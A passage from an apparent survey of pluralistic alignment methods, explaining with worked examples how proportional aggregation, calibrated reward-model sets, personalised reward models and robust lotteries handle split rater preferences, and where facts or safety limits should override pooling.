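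Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, designed a method to make answers proportional on purpose. They sort raters into groups by their favourite response and try to give each favourite a probability close to its group's share. This is difficult because comparisons don't record anyone's favourite. But everyone whose favourite is $y$ prefers $y$ to every other response, so the group can't be larger than the share of raters who prefer $y$ in any one contest. The lowest of these shares is therefore an upper limit on the size of the group:

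$$u(y) = \min_{z \neq y} P(y \succ z)$$

The method gives each response a probability proportional to this limit:

$$\pi(y) = \frac{u(y)}{\sum_z u(z)}$$

In the 100-rater example, A gets 55% in both its contests, so its limit is 55%. B's worst result is 45%, against A, and C's is 0%, against B. The limits add up to 100%, so the method gives A 55%, B 45% and C nothing, matching their shares of first choices. Neither group can push its favourite above these percentages by misreporting how it ranks the other two responses.

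When the limits add up to more than 1, as they usually do, the estimate is less accurate. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with six options. In one population, 60% of people rank them a, b, c, d, e, f, and the other 40% rank them in the reverse order. A second population has ten equal groups with different rankings, and produces the same percentages in every pairwise contest. In the second population, however, a is the favourite of 50%, b of 30% and c of 20%, and everyone ranks f fourth. A developer who has only the pairwise comparisons can't tell whether f is the favourite of 40% of people or of nobody.

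The method by Kim and colleagues treats the two populations alike, giving option a 23% and each of the other options about 15%. In the first population, option f therefore gets 15% instead of 40%, and 62% of the answers go to options that are nobody's favourite. Kim and colleagues prove that each favourite gets at least $1/\sum_z u(z)$ of its proper share, which is 38% here. They also prove that no method using only comparisons can guarantee more than $2/m$ of that share for every population, where $m$ is the number of options, which is one third with six options.

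Near-duplicates cause a more practical problem. Suppose the language model writes ten versions of A, and raters split evenly between any two of them. Each version is the favourite of only 5.5% of raters, but its limit is 0.5 because it beats B by 55% to 45% and ties with the other versions. The ten versions together get 92% of the probability, and B gets 8%. A developer would have to merge similar responses before using the method.

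Kim and colleagues prove that no Condorcet-consistent rule can be even loosely proportional. In the 100-rater example, a Condorcet-consistent rule gives B no probability, but a proportional rule must give it some. Kim and colleagues therefore let the developer choose a compromise by multiplying each $u(y)$ by $e^{s\,u(y)}$ before rescaling. The result is the proportional rule at $s = 0$ and approaches minimax, which is Condorcet-consistent, as $s$ grows. In the example, $s = 10$ gives A 77% and B 23%.

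One test of the trade-off used rankings of 20 films by 1,297 people. Standard RLHF and Nash learning chose films that people preferred to a random film about 78% and 77% of the time, respectively, but both gave at least one group's favourite zero probability. The proportional rule's choices won only 60% of these comparisons, but every group's favourite got at least 49% of its proper share.

The results for language models are less convincing. With 1,000 simulated people choosing among ten colours, the worst-served favourite colour received only 9% of its share under the proportional setting. On a dataset of general instructions, the method improved proportionality (1 is perfect) from 0.132 to 0.143 for groups that wanted different levels of expertise, and from 0.379 to 0.501 for groups that preferred different styles. An AI model sorted the responses into groups, which adds noise to these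 measurements. The method is promising for short, fixed lists of options, but there is little evidence so far that it works on free text.

### Sets of reward models that match the split

Another way to preserve a 55–45 split is to train several reward models and treat their scores as votes. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* calls a weighted set of reward models *pairwise calibrated* if, for every pair of responses, the total weight of the models that score one response higher equals the share of raters who prefer it. In the 100-rater example, two reward models are enough. One, with weight 0.55, ranks the responses A, B, C, and the other, with weight 0.45, ranks them B, C, A.

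The developer needs only a small set of reward models and doesn't need to know which rater gave which answer. Suppose a developer could copy the preferences of $k$ randomly chosen raters into $k$ equally weighted reward models. If a share $p$ of all raters prefer one response to another, the expected squared error in the models' estimate of $p$ is $p(1-p)/k$, which is at most $1/(4k)$. Some set of $k$ reward models must do at least as well as this average, so 25 models are enough for an average squared error of 0.01, or a typical error of 10 percentage points.

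Finding the best set of reward models is computationally hard, so the training procedure adds them one at a time. It fits the first reward model to the raters' vote shares, calculates the remaining error on each pair, and fits the next reward model to that error. If the first reward model ranks A above B, its ranking counts as a 100% vote for A. When only 55% of raters prefer A, this overstates the support for A, so the next reward model learns to favour B. After each step, the procedure adjusts all the weights to reduce the total error.

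The experiments used eight reward models, each built on an 8-billion-parameter language model, and four datasets with several judgments per pair, including one dataset where the judgments came from AI models. On new prompts, the first two to four reward models together had a lower error than any single reward model could achieve, and using more than about six brought little further improvement.

This comparison favours the set because it assigns a single reward model's whole vote to the response with the higher score. On a 55–45 pair, this gives a squared error of at least 0.20. A single Bradley–Terry model can have a lower error by predicting a 55% chance that a rater prefers the more popular response. But a language model trained to maximise that reward would still move towards one response, whereas a developer can train a separate language model on each member of the set.

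The developer can then have the system show all the language models' answers together, choose the one that best matches a user's stated preference, or pick one at random according to the weights. These options correspond to the three kinds of pluralism, so the developer can wait until after training to choose between them, and can choose differently for different prompts.

Like proportional alignment, calibration on pairs doesn't determine how many people like each option best. In the six-option example, a set of two reward models with opposite rankings matches every comparison, and so does a set of ten with the other rankings. Yet sampling from the first set gives f 40% of the time, while sampling from the second never does. The members of a calibrated set therefore needn't correspond to real groups of people. To learn how many people prefer each option to all others, a developer has to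 collect rankings or ask raters to pick the best of several responses.

### Reward models for individual users

A personalised reward model predicts what one person would prefer. For a single person, the average rating, the median, the Borda count and majority rule all pick the same response, that person's favourite. In the 100-rater example, giving everyone their favourite produces an average rating of 7.90, compared with 7.35 for giving everyone B. This is the best result however the two groups' points compare, so the developer doesn't have to decide how to weigh the groups against each other.

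The difficulty is that each person supplies very little data. *EpiPersona* (2026) reviews several solutions. Some developers summarise a user's preferences in words, some add a module that predicts a group's preferences from a few examples, and some compress a user's past choices into a short list of numbers that the reward model takes as input. The approach in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) learns a few reward functions $V_1, \dots, V_K$ that everyone shares, and gives each person $i$ their own weights:

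$$r_i(y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{ik}\,V_k(y), \qquad w_{ik} \ge 0, \quad \sum_k w_{ik} = 1$$

Suppose two shared functions match the ratings of the two groups in the 100-rater example. A new user who puts a weight $w$ on the larger group's function values A at $1 + 6w$ and B at $9 - 3w$, and so prefers A only if $w$ is above 8/9. If the user chooses A, the developer learns that $w$ is between 8/9 and 1, but if the user chooses B, the developer learns only that $w$ is below 8/9 and has to ask more questions.

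With a personalised reward model, the developer doesn't need a separate language model for each user. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) describes a simple alternative, in which a shared language model writes several responses and the user's reward model picks one. This only works if one of the responses suits the user, but Zhang and colleagues found in their study of language models in five countries that independent samples from one model often express similar values.

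*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tested leading reward models on individual preferences and found that they performed poorly. Benchmark scores correlated strongly with the quality of the responses that the reward models helped produce, so these weaknesses are likely to affect users.

Personalisation also doesn't remove every pooling decision. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) examines how a developer should divide a limited budget for human feedback among different types of user, which means deciding whose reward model will be more accurate. Some responses also affect people other than the user. For example, a moderation rule for an online forum has to be the same for everyone on it. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* uses its personalised reward models as potential members of a simulated jury. A jury needs a voting rule, so the developer still has to choose between majority contests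 and averages.

### Leaderboards and lotteries for several groups

When users can choose for themselves, a developer can offer a short list that includes something for each large group. Haghtalab and colleagues apply this idea to language model leaderboards. LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) fits a Bradley–Terry model to users' votes and publishes one ranking. In the six-option example, this ranking is a, b, c, d, e, f for both populations. In the second population, people who try only the top three will find their favourite, but in the first, 40% will find only the three models they like least.

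Haghtalab and colleagues use a condition called *local stability* to rule this out. A list of $k$ models is locally stable if, for every model outside the list, at most $1/k$ of users prefer that model to everything on the list. In the first population, 40% prefer f to all of a, b and c, so that list fails because the limit for three models is one third. Any list of three that includes both a and f passes, because everyone's favourite is on it. A leaderboard should meet the condition for its top two, its top three and so on.

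The algorithm fills about half the places with models that suit many users, identifies the users whom these models serve badly, and uses about half the remaining places for them. It repeats this until the list is full. For a list of $k$ models, provably at most about $16/k$ of users prefer any given outside model to the whole list. This guarantee is meaningless for a list of 16 or fewer, because $16/k$ is then at least 100%. In experiments based partly on LMArena data, however, the algorithm did much better than the guarantee, while the standard Bradley–Terry ranking sometimes violated local stability.

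The algorithm also requires more comparisons from each user than the Chatbot Arena data contain. The number per user grows roughly in proportion to the length of the list, and the algorithm chooses some of the comparisons based on earlier answers.

Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, take a different approach to the same problem. An ordinary maximal lottery pools everyone's votes, so a model that wins overall can do badly with one group. Their *robust lottery* instead maximises the lowest win rate that it can guarantee in any group, against any opponent. If $M_g$ contains the majority margins within group $g$, the robust lottery is the distribution $p$ that solves

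$$\max_p\; \min_g\; \min_q\; \sum_{y,z} p(y)\,q(z)\,M_g(y,z)$$

When LMArena votes were divided into four groups by prompt language, the ordinary maximal lottery put all its weight on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The robust lottery spread its weight over Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Opus 4, and had a substantially higher win rate in its worst group.

In the 100-rater example, a policy that always gives A would lose every contest with B in the smaller group. The robust lottery gives A and B half the time each, which guarantees a win rate of at least 25% in both groups. The lottery would be the same if the groups had 99 members and one, because group size doesn't appear in the formula. The method protects small groups more strongly than proportional alignment does, but like MaxMin-RLHF, it depends heavily on how the developer defines the groups. A robust lottery gives all its weight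 to a single response if that response wins its contests in every group, which is a much stronger reason to choose one winner than a majority in the pooled data.

### Objections and replies

Random dictatorship, which chooses a random rater's favourite response, can produce an answer that almost everyone dislikes. Suppose 100 raters each have a different favourite, which they rate 10 and everyone else rates 0, and they all rate one further response 9. Random dictatorship then produces a response with an average rating of 0.1. The response that everyone rates 9 is the Condorcet winner and also has the highest mean rating. The method by Kim and colleagues would give it about half the probability, but only because the method overestimates how many raters like it best. They acknowledge that their idea of proportionality depends only on raters' first choices.

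One reply is that a system can reflect the split without answering at random, by presenting several answers together and stating how much support each has. Random choice makes more sense for stories, images and recommendations, where people benefit from variety across many requests and an answer that doesn't suit them does little harm. Sorensen and colleagues agree that it is a poor fit when a system needs tight control, as in customer support. These replies limit where a developer should use proportional answers, but the example above still counts against random dictatorship.

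A proportional system can also produce harmful responses. If 10% of raters favour a response that insults a minority, the system gives that response 10% of the time. A Condorcet-consistent rule never gives it, provided that another response beats all its rivals. But if 55% favour the insult, the proportional system gives it 55% of the time and the Condorcet-consistent rule gives it every time. Under either rule, unacceptable responses still have to be ruled out before pooling begins. Sorensen and colleagues suggest doing this for a proportional system by restricting it to reasonable answers.

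*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* proposes a more automatic filter that removes reward models that disagree with the population unusually often. It proves that removing them has a limited effect on calibration. In the 100-rater example, the smaller group's reward model disagrees with a random rater on 37% of pairs and the larger group's on 30%, so the filter would keep both. However, the filter can miss harmful reward models because it only measures how unusual a model is across all prompts. A reward model that agrees with most people on 99% of prompts and rewards responses that endorse violence on the rest would pass easily.

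Halpern and colleagues warn that adapting to users can also narrow what they read and reinforce what they already believe. Limiting how far the system adapts is a common response, and *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* defends small sets of reward models partly on this ground. But someone who always gets answers from the same one of four models may still hear only one point of view. The paper's experiments measured how well the reward models matched the raters' split and how much the models differed from one another, so they provide no evidence about effects on users' beliefs.

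A more direct safeguard is to limit what a system adapts to. It can learn that someone wants short answers or vegetarian recipes without learning to agree with their politics. On contested political questions, it can describe the main positions to everyone and let users ask for the strongest case for any of them. The developer must still decide which perspectives users may ask for. Sorensen and colleagues add that steering by broad categories such as nationality can become stereotyping, so stated preferences are a safer guide than group membership.

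### Questions that facts or safety settle

Some questions shouldn't be put to a vote. If 55 raters prefer a response with the wrong dose of a medicine and 45 prefer the right one, the majority is mistaken, and a proportional system would give the wrong dose 55% of the time. Averaging, medians and personalised rewards don't help either, because the correct dose depends on evidence about the medicine. Raters' judgments are useful here only for finding the right answer, so a developer should give more weight to raters who are more likely to know it.

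Sorensen and colleagues define a correct answer as one that someone can conclusively verify, or one that the overwhelming majority of people from various backgrounds would agree with. Verification is the better test, since almost everyone can share the same misconception. They call an answer reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a substantial part of the population agrees with it. The second condition can also admit popular errors, and presenting such an error and a well-supported finding as two reasonable views would create false balance, a risk that Sorensen and colleagues recognise.

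Many prompts combine facts and values, and a developer can treat the two parts differently. How much a universal basic income would cost is an empirical question, even if the estimates are uncertain. Whether it would be worth the cost depends partly on values, so the answer should reflect raters' disagreement on that point. Other disputes disappear once the question is clear. For example, raters don't need to vote on whether Malaysia dates from 1957 or 1963, because a good answer can explain that Malaya became independent in 1957 and joined with other territories to form Malaysia in 1963.

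Safety limits also need to come before pooling. Instructions for making a weapon are unacceptable even if most raters find them helpful or a particular user wants them. On highly contested or sensitive subjects, *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* suggests that a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer than one that mirrors the population. It also warns that too many refusals make a system less useful and that an answer that seems neutral can still be biased.

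Whether unsafe responses are removed before or after training the reward model can change which response ranks first. In the 100-rater example, if C were unsafe, removing it before training would put A first, while removing it afterwards would leave B first. Unsafe responses should be removed before training, because raters' opinions of a response the system will never give are a poor reason to choose between the responses it can give.
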